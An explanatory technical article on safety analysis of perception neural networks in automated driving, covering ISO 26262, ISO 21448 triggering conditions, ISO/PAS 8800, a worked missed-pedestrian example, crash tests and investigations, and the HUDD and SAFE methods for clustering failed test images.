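# Safety analysis of deep neural networks: from test failures to hazard triggers and the safety case

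## What safety analysis asks of a neural network that perceives

A deep neural network (DNN) for perception turns the output of a sensor, such as a camera or a laser scanner (LiDAR), into a description of the scene. Carmakers use such networks to find lanes, vehicles and people. Safety analysis is the branch of engineering concerned with how a system could injure someone, how likely that is, and what has to change before the system goes into use. Its established methods require a written specification of a component's correct behaviour and a way to inspect how the component works. A perception DNN has neither, so engineers have to learn about its weaknesses largely from the tests it fails.

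### From camera image to bounding box

YOLO ("You Only Look Once") is a common family of networks for finding objects in images. It divides the image into a grid and, for each cell, predicts bounding boxes (rectangles around possible objects) together with a confidence score and a class such as "pedestrian". When several boxes cover the same object, the algorithm measures their overlap as the area they share divided by the total area they cover. It then discards the redundant boxes and outputs a short list of those that remain.

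The network computes boxes from pixels by arithmetic. Each layer multiplies its inputs by stored numbers, called weights, sums the products, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the results on. In training, engineers supply images with the correct answer for each, called the ground truth, and an algorithm adjusts the weights step by step to bring the output closer to that answer. The engineers choose the images and the layout of the layers but do not set the weights themselves.

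Engineers test the network by running it on images it was not trained on and comparing its output with the ground truth. A DNN failure is an output that does not match the ground truth, or that differs from it by more than a threshold the engineers have set.

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) documented this work for SMIRK, an open-source system that brakes for pedestrians in a driving simulator. They staged 4,928 scenes in the simulator, which supplied the ground truth for every pixel. Each of eight human figures walked 616 combinations of route, speed and distance. They used three figures for development, two for the developers' own tests and three for a final check by independent testers, so a network that had only memorised its training figures would have done badly in the final check.

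### Why neither the code nor a specification settles the matter

A programmer who suspects a fault in ordinary software can look for it by reading the code. In a DNN, the code only specifies how to multiply and add. The behaviour depends on the weights, and no single weight represents "leg" or "coat". The largest AI models have up to trillions of such parameters, and slight variations in the input can change the output significantly (Nolte, Salem and colleagues, *What's Really Different with AI?*, 2025).

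The missing specification is a separate difficulty. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, ask what the specification for recognising a pedestrian would be. People do not define the category only by necessary and sufficient conditions; they also rely on examples. Engineers can still write a partial specification. For example, *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) gives the rule that a pedestrian must be less than nine feet tall, which can filter out some false detections. Czarnecki and Salay (2019), in *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving*, propose that the specification cover pose, extent, movement and activity, along with lighting, occlusion, clothing and the density of foot traffic.

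Such a list can always be extended. *PCICF* (2025), a paper on classifying pedestrian crossings, cites an example from an ISO standard in which a detection algorithm misses a skateboarder because skateboarders move faster than the walkers in the training data. Borg and colleagues limited their requirement to upright people, so SMIRK is not required to detect someone sitting or lying on the road.

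Salay and Czarnecki reject using the training images as the specification, an approach Zeller calls "specification by example" in *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems using Machine Learning*. A specification covers every input of a given kind, possibly infinitely many, whereas a training set is finite and may not be representative. Dangerous cases are often rare, so they tend to be scarce in the data too.

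They also calculated what share of the software verification and testing methods recommended by ISO 26262, the main safety standard for vehicle electronics, would still apply under each gap, giving double weight to the highly recommended methods. Without a specification but with a readable program, about half of each kind still apply. With a specification but an unreadable program, 97% of the testing methods still apply, but only 26% of the verification methods, which include inspecting the design. These figures do not measure how much safety is lost, but they explain why safety analysis relies so heavily on testing. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) adds that testing, too, is generally incomplete when nobody can fully specify the function.

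Engineers therefore set tolerable error rates. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) gives the example of a requirement to detect any pedestrian within 50 m, with a position error of at most 1 m along the road, and notes that no current perception system can meet it with certainty. For SMIRK, Borg and colleagues allowed the network to miss up to 7% of pedestrians within 50 m. They also required that, in 99% of sequences of five consecutive images, the network miss a pedestrian within 80 m in at most one image.

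### One missed pedestrian

From here on, the example is a car with one forward-facing camera and one DNN. The network draws boxes around pedestrians, software estimates each person's position from the box, and the car brakes automatically when a collision is imminent. A driver sits at the wheel and is supposed to watch the road. SMIRK is the most similar documented system, but it also has a radar. The radar detects an object less than four seconds from collision, and the network then decides whether the object is a pedestrian. The example car has no radar, so it will not brake for a person the network misses.

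Every such system has an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions under which its designers intend it to operate. SMIRK's ODD is deliberately very narrow, covering only rural single-lane roads in clear daylight with the sun overhead, at speeds up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. The example car's ODD has the same speed limit but includes towns and dusk.

Suppose the car is travelling at 70 km/h at dusk when a man in a dark coat steps onto the road 78 m ahead, four seconds away. The camera takes ten images a second, so the car covers just under 2 m between images. In the first image, the network assigns the man a confidence score below the threshold and outputs no box. This is a DNN failure because the ground truth contains one pedestrian and the output contains none.

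One such failure hardly matters, because the next image comes a tenth of a second later. But the network goes on missing him for three seconds, or about thirty images. The same man in the same coat under the same light appears in every image, so whatever hid him in the first probably hides him in the second. If a network missed 7% of pedestrians at random, independently in each image, it would miss the same pedestrian five times in a row in fewer than two of every million five-image sequences.

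All this time the braking software receives an empty list and does nothing, which is correct behaviour for an empty list. The car is now in a hazardous state because it is not braking for a pedestrian in its path. A hazard is a potential source of harm at the level of the whole system. The network finally draws a box around the pedestrian when he is 20 m away. Full braking at, say, 8 m/s² takes about 24 m to stop the car even if the brakes act at once, so the car strikes him at roughly 27 km/h, and his injury is the harm.

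If the network had instead missed a man standing well back on the pavement, the DNN failure would not have created a hazard. If the driver had braked in time, there would have been a hazard but no harm. Terms vary in the literature. *Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems* (2020), on highly automated driving, uses "error" for the network's wrong output and "failure" for a malfunction of the whole vehicle, but it makes the same distinction and also warns that not every network error becomes a vehicle failure.

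### Severity, exposure and controllability

ISO 26262 defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and harm as physical injury or damage to people's health. The Korean glossary *ISO 26262 용어* reproduces both definitions. A fatal collision that almost never happens and a frequent bump that causes bruises may carry comparable risk.

Early in a project nobody can calculate that probability, so engineers sort each hazardous event into classes. They rate how bad the injury would be (severity), how often the vehicle is in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous (exposure), and how well the driver or others could prevent the harm (controllability). *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) lists the classes as follows.

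| Level | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light and moderate injuries | Very low probability | Simply controllable |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Low probability | Normally controllable |
| 3 | Life-threatening injuries, survival uncertain | Medium probability | Difficult to control or uncontrollable |
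| 4 | | High probability | |

The three ratings together determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which sets how rigorous the development must be, from A for the lowest risk to D for the highest. When all three ratings are at least 1, the standard's table is equivalent to adding S, E and C. A sum of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. A lower sum gives "QM", for quality management, which requires no special safety measures under ISO 26262.

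In the example car, an unbraked collision at 70 km/h has severity S3. If the car often meets people crossing the road, exposure is E4. An attentive driver can simply brake, which suggests controllability C1 and hence ASIL B. If the driver is inattentive, controllability worsens to C3, and missing the same pedestrian is rated ASIL D. E4 rates only how often people cross in front of the car, so an estimate of the risk also needs the rate at which the network misses them.

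Borg and colleagues held a workshop that identified two hazards of SMIRK. The first is a missed pedestrian, which they rated very high in severity but also high in controllability, since the driver can brake. The second is ghost braking, in which the car brakes hard for a person who is not there. This can also kill, and the driver has practically no chance to counteract it. With a lower confidence threshold, the system detects more pedestrians but also makes more false detections, so reducing the first hazard increases the second.

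### The three ISO documents

ISO 26262 covers faults. In the example car, these would include a broken camera cable, a memory error that corrupts the weights, or a programming mistake in the braking software. The work starts with a hazard analysis and risk assessment of the vehicle. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) outlines how engineers derive safety goals from the hazards, then hardware and software requirements from the goals. ISO issued the first edition in November 2011 (ISO, 2011). The current edition dates from December 2018, according to the German standards body DIN's record for Part 2, *Road vehicles*. A revision is under way, and ISO's draft *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* is due to enter a twelve-week ballot on 14 October 2026. The draft's scope excludes a system's nominal performance, as the 2011 edition's did. The case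 of the man in the dark coat falls under that exclusion, since nothing in the car broke.

ISO 21448 addresses the gap by covering the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which is the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies. These are weaknesses in the specification or performance of a system that has no fault. The first and current edition, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), replaced ISO's preliminary specification of the same title (2019) in June 2022. Its scope explicitly includes emergency intervention systems, such as automatic braking, and foreseeable misuse, but excludes cyberattacks. Engineers identify hazards, look for insufficiencies and the triggering conditions that activate them, modify the design, and then evaluate known and unknown scenarios. Abbaspour and colleagues rate a hands-off driving feature that switches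 on outside its ODD at S2 for severity, E2 for exposure and C2 for controllability, which is only QM under ISO 26262. ISO 21448 still requires developers to assess the remaining risk, because severity and controllability are both above zero, regardless of exposure. ISO opened a study of a working draft for the next edition on 3 July 2026.

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, is a publicly available specification (PAS) for AI in road vehicles, including the DNN in the example car. ISO published the first edition in December 2024, and it complements the other two documents. It concerns dangerous vehicle behaviour that arises from insufficient outputs, systematic errors or random hardware errors of AI elements. Its guidance covers the AI system from safety requirements through data, training and testing to monitoring on the road. It concentrates on machine learning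 but does not go into the details of particular methods such as DNNs. Nolte and colleagues observe that it presupposes a finished safety analysis of the whole system and gives engineers no specific method for connecting that analysis to the network. ISO has listed the document as due for revision since 10 February 2026.

### After a failed test

Suppose the man in the dark coat appears in a test set instead of on a road. The engineers have an image, the correct answer and an output with no box around him. They need to find out what triggered the failure, but they cannot tell from the image alone whether it was the coat, the dusk, the angle of his body or some combination of these. They also need to know whether the failure matters, which depends on how long the network keeps missing him and what the rest of the car does meanwhile. If it does, they need to know how often the car will meet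 the same conditions in its ODD and how often the network will fail in them.

The engineers may then retrain the network, add a radar or take dusk out of the ODD. In each case they must decide what they can still claim in the car's safety case, the structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for its stated use. "The network finds 93% of pedestrians" would be a poor claim, because the 7% it misses could all be people in dark coats at dusk.

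## When an environmental condition counts as a hazard trigger

Whether the dusk or the man's dark coat counts as a trigger depends on the definition. ISO's definition is based on the vehicle's behavior, while some research on failed test images uses definitions based only on the network's output.

### The ISO 21448 chain

ISO (2022) defines a triggering condition as a specific condition of a scenario that initiates a system reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour. It may involve the light, the weather, the road, another person's movements or the car itself, such as its tyre pressure. It matters only if the system has a functional insufficiency that the condition can activate.

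An insufficiency of specification is a gap or error in what the designers asked for. ISO's example is an adaptive cruise control that follows too closely because the distance is incompletely specified. A performance insufficiency is a limit of technical capability, such as the range of a sensor. When a condition activates an insufficiency in one element of the system, such as the DNN, it causes an output insufficiency, which may contribute to hazardous behaviour of the whole vehicle.

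| Link in the chain | Meaning | The man in the dark coat |
|---|---|---|
| Triggering condition | Condition of the scenario that starts the reaction | A person in dark clothing crosses at dusk |
| Functional insufficiency | Weakness that the condition activates | The network does not reliably detect dark clothing in low light |
| Output insufficiency | Inadequate output of one element | No box for about thirty images |
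| Hazardous behaviour | Dangerous behaviour of the vehicle | The car does not brake |
| Harm | Injury | The car strikes him at roughly 27 km/h |

Harm also requires that someone is in the car's path and that nobody gains control in time. ISO treats both as contributing factors rather than sources of the harm.

In the example car, the network's weakness is enough to cause the hazardous behaviour, because no other component detects pedestrians. ISO calls such a weakness a single-point functional insufficiency. If the engineers added a radar that could also start the braking, the car would fail to brake only when both the network and the radar missed the man. The network's weakness would then be a multiple-point insufficiency.

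The definition also covers conditions that contribute to a system's inability to prevent, or to detect and mitigate, foreseeable indirect misuse, such as a driver falling asleep while a hands-free assistant steers. The driver's sleep is not itself a triggering condition, because it does not make the assistant steer wrongly. ISO describes a crash that requires three things at once: an inattentive driver, a condition that keeps the driver-monitoring camera from detecting the inattention, and a condition that sends the car on a wrong path.

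ISO calls a condition a potential triggering condition until engineers have established that it can start such a reaction. After one failed test image, dusk and the dark coat are only potential triggering conditions.

### From "triggering event" to "triggering condition"

The 2019 specification used the term "triggering event", which ISO defined as specific conditions of a driving scenario that initiate a system reaction "possibly leading to a hazardous event". The term was awkward for lasting conditions, such as half an hour of dusk, because the same document defined an event as an occurrence at a particular place and time. The draft of the next edition, ISO (2021), used "triggering conditions" in the title of clause 7, which covers how engineers identify them. The final 2022 text added "potential" before the term.

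The more useful change is in the example that accompanies the definition. In both editions, an automatic braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle and brakes. The 2019 example ends there, so a reader could take the mistake itself for the trigger. In the 2022 edition, ISO adds that the triggering condition is the circumstance that leads to the mistake, whereas the system's low accuracy is the performance insufficiency. Engineers therefore cannot list "the network misclassified the sign" as a trigger.

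FAME's *Triggering condition* (2024), a glossary entry for automated driving, still gives the 2019 definition and the unexplained example under the new term, but cites the 2022 edition as its source.

### When the network's failure defines the trigger

Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2022), in *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events in DNN-based safety-critical systems*, call events that trigger DNN failures "hazard-triggering events". They studied networks that observe a driver's face, for instance to detect drowsiness. Their example of such an event is a head turned beyond a certain angle with a shadow on the face. A single failed image might show a head turned by 43 degrees, but engineers want the general condition, such as "more than 40 degrees", so that they can estimate how often drivers are in that position. Fahmy and colleagues connect this work to clause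 7 of the 2019 specification and to the exposure rating in risk assessment.

The definition suits debugging because every failed test image qualifies, so engineers can start grouping the images by suspected cause without modeling the rest of the car. But it covers only the network's output. An engineer who copies the resulting list of causes into an ISO 21448 analysis will include some conditions that aren't hazard triggers and miss some that are.

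The list will contain conditions that endanger nobody. Suppose the example car passes 1,000 people in dark coats at dusk. The network misses 300 of them in at least one image, but only 12 of those 300 are in the car's path and stay undetected long enough to delay braking. Counting all 300 as encounters with the hazard overstates its frequency by a factor of 25.

Other conditions will be absent from the list because the network can be right while the car behaves dangerously. On packed snow, where the brakes might achieve only 2 m/s², a car travelling at 70 km/h needs about 94 m to stop. If the network detects the man at 78 m and the car brakes at once, it still hits him at about 29 km/h. The snow activated a limit of the brakes, and the DNN did not fail. A person lying on the road may also be absent from the list if the requirement covers only upright people and the annotators labelled only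 those, because an output without a box then matches the ground truth.

The list also depends on the threshold the engineers set for a DNN failure. If they raise the allowed error in a pedestrian's position from 1 m to 2 m, some "hazard-triggering events" disappear from the list, although the car drives as before.

Conditions inferred from failed images are therefore best treated as potential triggering conditions until someone has traced their effect through the vehicle.

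### Safety concerns as causes of insufficiencies

The triggering condition explains when the network fails, but not why it has the weakness. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) addresses the why by listing fourteen "safety concerns", which it defines as sources of functional insufficiencies in a DNN. The right-hand column of the table below applies each concern to the example car.

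| Origin | Safety concern | Possible form in the example car |
|---|---|---|
| Open world | The ODD cannot be specified in full detail | No list covers every coat, posture and street lamp |
| | Data cover the ODD incompletely | The training set has few people at dusk |
| | The world changes over time | Electric scooters appear after data collection |
| Data | Leakage between training and test data | Near-identical images from one drive are in both sets |
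| | Poor labels | Annotators overlooked people in shadow |
| | Biased data | Walkers far outnumber wheelchair users |
| | Domain mismatch | The training images came from a different camera |
| DNN | Side effects of training choices | Missing a person costs no more in training than confusing a bus with a truck |
| | Unreliable uncertainty estimates | Confidence stays high on unfamiliar images |
| | Brittleness | A slight change of light makes the box vanish |
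| | Incomprehensibility | The weights do not reveal why the network missed the man |
| Evaluation | Intention, specification and implementation diverge | Two networks with equal scores miss different people |
| | Metrics ignore safety | A missed person counts the same at 10 m and at 200 m |
| | Behaviour in rare cases is unknown | The test set has nobody kneeling at dusk |

The list is useful because the remedy depends on the cause. If the network misses people at dusk because it saw too few of them in training, more dusk images should help. If it misses them because annotators overlooked people in the shadows, the annotators may overlook them in the new images too. Abrecht and colleagues note that different concerns can produce the same output insufficiency but need different countermeasures.

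The fourteen entries relate to failures in different ways. Brittleness or bad training labels can make the network miss a person. A metric that ignores distance doesn't change a finished network, but it keeps engineers from seeing the network's weakness. Abrecht and colleagues describe incomprehensibility as a problem for the safety argument. They developed the list from nine earlier concerns in discussions with safety experts, and the list does not show how often each concern leads to a failure. They also point out that the open-world and evaluation groups apply to any perception component, with or without a DNN. Nolte and colleagues likewise argue for distinguishing between risks from an open environment and risks specific to AI.

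### Hard cases

In the example of the turned head and the shadow, if the network copes with each alone but fails when both occur, the triggering condition is the combination. ISO explicitly allows for several conditions that build up gradually. The exposure estimate must then cover the combination too. If drivers turn their heads 10% of the time and have a shadow on their faces 5% of the time, both occur together 0.5% of the time if they are independent, but 5% of the time if the shadow falls only on turned heads. A failure of this network is also dangerous only when the driver is drowsy and the monitoring system fails to respond.

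*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) assigns hardware damage to ISO 26262 and interference from the environment to ISO 21448. A broken lens therefore falls under ISO 26262, while mud on an intact lens is a possible triggering condition under ISO 21448. ISO gives a sensor blocked by ice as an example of such a condition. A lens that slowly clouds with age is harder to classify, because Possenti and colleagues class ageing as a hardware fault, while Abrecht and colleagues list ageing sensors among the reasons why input data drift away from the training data. The safest course is to record it in both the ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 analyses.

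Fog can still be a trigger when the ODD excludes it. ISO classifies switching on a system outside the ODD stated in the user manual as direct misuse, and foreseeable direct misuse is a potential triggering condition, whether or not the car can prevent it. The example car's braking function is always on, so it can end up operating in fog without the driver switching it on. If the ODD excludes fog, the engineers no longer have to show that the network works in fog, but they do have to show that the car recognises fog or that the driver knows the braking may not work.

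Whether an attacker's sticker counts as a triggering condition is disputed. Abrecht and colleagues use an adversarial patch, a pattern designed to mislead a network, as an example of a triggering condition that makes a car miss a stop sign. ISO 21448 leaves attacks on a vehicle's security vulnerabilities to ISO/SAE 21434. Yet a torn poster that happened to have the same effect as the sticker would be a triggering condition, and it would activate the same brittleness in the network. It makes sense to keep the brittleness in the SOTIF analysis and leave the likelihood of an attack to the security analysis, because attackers choose when to attack and traffic statistics cannot predict that.

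A wrong label is never a triggering condition, because it is not part of any driving scenario. It may cause an insufficiency if it is in the training data. In the test data, it can make a correct DNN output look like a failure, and engineers may then search the image for a trigger that does not exist.

A road sign that the network has never seen can also be a triggering condition, even in good weather and light. If the specification omits the sign, this is an insufficiency of specification. If the specification includes the sign but the network fails to recognise it, this is an insufficiency of performance. Abrecht and colleagues add that if the network mistakes the new sign for another one that also requires stopping, the car still stops, so there is no hazardous behaviour.

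### How light and weather degrade sensor data

Each pixel in a camera sensor collects light until it is full. A low sun fills the pixels it falls on, leaving a white area without detail. Some of its light also scatters in the windscreen and between the lens elements, which reduces contrast across the rest of the image. A pedestrian in front of the sun becomes a dark outline or disappears in the glare.

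In darkness the problem is random variation. Light arrives in photons, and if a pixel collects N photons on average, the count varies by about √N. Suppose that in daylight a pixel showing the dark coat collects 10,000 photons and one showing the road behind it collects 11,000. The difference of 1,000 is about ten times the random variation. With a hundredth of the light, the counts are 100 and 110, and the difference is no larger than the variation. The network can reduce the variation by combining neighbouring pixels, but this loses fine detail. A longer exposure collects more light but blurs anything that moves.

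Raindrops on the windscreen or camera lens act as small lenses that distort the scene behind them. A wet road reflects the car's own headlight beams forward, away from the camera, but reflects other vehicles' lights into the camera.

Fog reduces a pedestrian's contrast by scattering light from the pedestrian away from the camera and scattering other light into it. The fraction of contrast that remains is e^(−βd), where d is the distance to the pedestrian and β expresses the density of the fog. If visibility means the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains, β is about 3 divided by the visibility. In fog with a visibility of 100 m, about 10% of the contrast remains at 78 m and 55% at 20 m.

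LiDAR sends out laser pulses and calculates distance from the time they take to return, about half a microsecond for an object 78 m away. It supplies its own light, so it works in the dark, although a black coat may absorb much of the pulse. Sunlight contains the laser's wavelength and adds noise at the detector. In fog, the pulse passes through droplets on the way out and on the way back. If the fog scatters the laser as strongly as visible light, the sensor receives less than 1% of the light it would get back from the man at 78 m in clear air. Fog droplets and raindrops near the sensor also reflect the pulse, and these reflections can appear as objects that are not there.

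Radar is much less sensitive to all of this. Its waves are about 4 mm long, far larger than fog droplets. Possenti and colleagues describe it as largely immune to poor lighting and highly resilient to bad weather. It has other weaknesses, including ghost targets caused by signals that bounce off several surfaces.

These losses occur before the network runs. Training can help a DNN make better use of a poor image, but it cannot restore information the sensor never recorded.

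### Emergency braking and reflective clothing

Emergency braking for pedestrians reduces the pedestrian crash rate by 27% overall but has a negligible effect on dark roads, according to *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors*, a January 2025 release from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). IIHS is a US research body funded by insurers. The study behind the release shows that the effect of a condition can be hard to guess.

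In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2024) drove three 2023 car models at 40 km/h towards an adult-sized mannequin crossing the road at night. The mannequin wore black, white, black with a reflective jacket, or black with reflective strips placed to emphasise body movement. Light towers provided 0, 10 or 20 lux at the crossing. The cars used low beams in all twelve combinations of clothing and lighting, and high beams in one additional test with black clothing and no road lighting.

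| | Honda CR-V | Mazda CX-5 | Subaru Forester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials ending in a collision | 84% | 88% | 2% |
| Speed reduction: black clothing, low beams, no road lighting | None | 30% | 100% |
| Speed reduction: black clothing, high beams, no road lighting | 40% | 68% | 100% |
| Speed reduction: reflective strips | None | None | 100% in all but one trial |

The strips make a person easier for human drivers to recognise, yet the Honda and the Mazda did not slow down at all for a mannequin wearing them. In Carrier Management (2025), Kidd said that the moving strips "probably confounded their sensors". The Subaru's only failure also involved strips, at 10 lux, but it still slowed by more than 80%. The strips may reflect headlights so strongly that the camera picks up bright bars but not the outline of the body, though this was not tested.

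Because Kidd and Spivey varied the clothing under controlled lighting, their tests provide better evidence of a trigger than crash records can. The results differed greatly between the cars, so whether reflective strips are a triggering condition depends on the system. The tests do not identify the insufficiency. Kidd and Spivey measured the cars' speed, and they conclude that either the hardware is inadequate or the detection algorithms are too brittle. They tested one car of each model, at a single approach speed.

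### Tesla's driving software in reduced visibility

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation in October 2024 after a Tesla Model Y struck and killed a pedestrian while Tesla's driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving (FSD), was engaged. CarComplaints.com's *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare* reports that the original case also included three other crashes. FSD relies only on cameras, and a separate function, degradation detection, should warn the driver when the cameras can no longer see well enough.

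In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis of 3,203,754 vehicles. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes NHTSA's finding that, in the crashes it reviewed, FSD either did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. In further crashes that NHTSA found in Tesla's responses, FSD also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla had updated the degradation detection after the pedestrian's death, but the update would have affected only three of the nine crashes then in the case. News reports differ on the number of crashes with injuries. Infostart's *Bajban a Tesla önvezető álmai* (2026) lists one fatal crash and two with injuries, plus six more under review. A later Chinese report counts nine crashes, one fatal and one with an injury.

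In ISO 21448 terms, glare, fog or dust appears to have activated two insufficiencies at once, one in detecting the road user ahead and one in detecting that the cameras were impaired. Multiplying their failure rates as if they were independent would greatly underestimate the risk, because the warning tends to fail in the same conditions as the perception it is meant to back up.

The crashes do not give a failure rate, because nobody has published how far these cars drive with FSD in glare or fog, and NHTSA believes that gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting. Unwanted behaviour also does not always lead the regulator to find a serious hazard. On 2 July 2026 NHTSA closed a 2022 evaluation of 695,000 Teslas over unexpected braking, citing low demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

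On the same day, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests for information in the reduced-visibility case. 快科技's Chinese report *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026) relays the details from the news site Electrek. NHTSA wants the records behind an internal Tesla document whose title translates as "Radar saves us". It is also examining a 2024 change that turned the degradation alert from red to yellow and removed its sound. Tesla had until 12 August to respond or face fines of up to $27,874 a day. As of late July 2026, the engineering analysis, the last stage before NHTSA closes a case or pursues a recall, was still open.

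## Grouping failed test images by suspected cause

When the network fails on a single image of the man in the dark coat, the cause could be the dusk, the coat or his posture. If engineers find forty similar failures, they can look for what the images have in common. Researchers at the University of Luxembourg have automated the sorting of failed images with clustering algorithms, which group similar items.

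### Inspecting failures by hand

Without such tools, engineers look through all the failed images for recurring features. They sometimes use heatmaps, coloured overlays that show how strongly each pixel influenced the output. If the overlays keep highlighting the same object, that object may be causing the failures.

Inspecting failed test images by hand is slow. *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning* (Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues, 2020) describes work with IEE, a supplier of in-car sensors. One of IEE's networks, which classifies the direction of a driver's gaze, failed on 5,371 of 132,630 simulated test images. Looking at each failure once, for ten seconds, would take about 15 hours.

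Engineers can also overlook rare causes. The simulator sampled head angles evenly between 160 and 220 degrees, so few images show a head turned fully to one side, with one eye barely visible. The network may be unreliable in that position, but there are too few of these images to have much effect on its overall accuracy of 96%.

A root-cause cluster is a set of failure-inducing inputs that a clustering algorithm groups by similarity and that engineers presume share a cause. This assumes that inputs that fail for the same reason produce similar numbers inside a neural network. HUDD (Heatmap-based Unsupervised Debugging of DNNs) takes these numbers from the network under test, while SAFE (Safety Analysis based on Feature Extraction) takes them from an unrelated network. With either method, a person must still look at a few images from each cluster and name the suspected cause.

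### HUDD: clustering by relevance

HUDD uses layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to estimate how much each neuron contributed to a wrong output. The network processes the failed image as usual while software records each neuron's activation, the number it passes on. LRP then starts from the output score and works backwards, dividing the score among the neurons of each earlier layer:

R_i = Σ_k (z_ik / Σ_m z_mk) · R_k, with z_ik = a_i · max(w_ik, 0)

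Here R_k is the relevance of neuron k in the later layer, a_i is the activation of neuron i in the earlier layer, and w_ik is the weight that connects them. This version is for simple linear layers and ignores negative weights.

Suppose a neuron with relevance 0.8 receives input from three neurons with activations 2, 4 and 3, through weights 0.6, 0.2 and −0.5. Their contributions are 1.2, 0.8 and 0, because negative products count as 0. The three neurons therefore receive 60%, 40% and none of the relevance, or 0.48, 0.32 and 0, which still add up to 0.8.

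The relevances of all neurons in a layer form that layer's heatmap. One layer of AlexNet, an older image classifier whose design IEE's gaze network follows, has 169 × 256 = 43,264 values. HUDD rescales the values to between 0 and 1, using the lowest and highest value in that layer across all failed images. It then calculates the Euclidean distance between every two images a and b from their rescaled heatmaps H:

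d(a, b) = √Σ(H_a − H_b)²

Suppose a layer has only two neurons, and four failed images have the heatmaps A = (0.9, 0.1), B = (0.8, 0.2), C = (0.1, 0.9) and D = (0.2, 0.7). A and B are 0.14 apart, C and D are 0.22 apart, and every other pair is at least 0.78 apart.

Agglomerative clustering starts with each image in its own cluster and repeatedly merges two clusters. HUDD uses Ward's rule, which selects the merger that least increases the total squared distance between images and their cluster centres. In the example, the algorithm merges A with B, which adds 0.01 to the total, and then C with D, which adds 0.025. Merging the two resulting clusters would add 0.91.

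To decide where to stop, HUDD calculates a weighted average of the distances within clusters (WICD) for each possible number of clusters K:

WICD = (1/K) · Σ_j ICD_j · n_j/n

ICD_j is the average distance between pairs of images in cluster j, n_j is the number of images in that cluster, and n is the total number of images. If a cluster of one image counts as zero, WICD in the example is 0.70 for one cluster, 0.09 for two, 0.02 for three and 0 for four. The knee-point method finds where the curve levels off, here at two clusters. HUDD applies the method to the slope of the curve because the bend is easier to locate there.

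HUDD repeats these steps for each layer and keeps the clusters from the layer with the lowest WICD. This comparison may favour small layers because distances in a larger layer add up more differences, even though rescaling puts the values of all layers in the same range. If the typical difference per neuron were the same, distances in a layer of 43,264 values would be 3.25 times as large as in one of 4,096.

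Fahmy and colleagues applied HUDD to six networks and obtained between 14 and 71 clusters for each. Engineers who inspect five images per cluster look at between 1.5% and 23% of the failed images. The researchers left measuring the actual time savings to future work.

They checked whether the clusters reflected plausible causes of failure by using simulated images, for which they knew settings such as head angle and eye opening. They listed values likely to cause errors, such as a gaze angle on the border between two classes. A cluster passed if, for one of these settings, its images varied much less than the full set of failures and their average was near a listed value. The share of clusters that passed was 87% for gaze, 88% for head pose and 57% for drowsiness.

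Some findings were not on the list. In two head-pose clusters, the faces showed white teeth, which did not appear in the training images. One gaze cluster contained eyes looking straight ahead. The engineers had left a class for this direction out of the specification, so more training images of the existing eight classes would not solve the problem.

### SAFE: clustering by appearance

In *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs based on Feature Extraction*, Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues (2022) replaced the heatmaps with features from VGG-16. VGG-16 is an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million labelled pictures. Its layers respond to edges, textures and shapes that occur in many kinds of image. Their method, SAFE, resizes each failed image to 224 × 224 pixels, runs it through VGG-16 and records 512 numbers from a layer near the output.

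Principal component analysis (PCA) then reduces the 512 numbers to 256. It finds the directions in which the images differ most and describes each image by its position along them.

The clustering algorithm, DBSCAN, groups images in dense regions and does not require the number of clusters in advance. It has two settings, a distance ε and a minimum number of points, MinPts. An image with at least MinPts images within ε, counting itself, is a core point. Core points within ε of each other belong to the same cluster, together with any other images within ε of them. DBSCAN labels the remaining images as noise.

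Suppose nine images have positions 1.0, 1.2, 1.4, 1.6, 5.0, 5.1, 5.2, 9.0 and 9.1 on a single scale, with ε = 0.3 and MinPts = 3. The first four form a cluster. The images at 1.0 and 1.6 are twice ε apart, but they are connected through the two core points between them. The next three form a second cluster. The images at 9.0 and 9.1 are close together, but two images are too few to form a cluster, so DBSCAN treats them as noise.

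To choose ε, SAFE sorts the distances from each image to its nearest neighbour and finds the point where they begin to rise sharply. It then tries several values of MinPts and keeps the one with the highest average silhouette index, which for one image is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the average distance to the other images in its cluster and b is the average distance to those in the nearest other cluster. A value close to 1 means that the image is much closer to its own cluster. For 1,580 head-pose failures, this procedure gave ε = 0.9, MinPts = 9 and 20 clusters.

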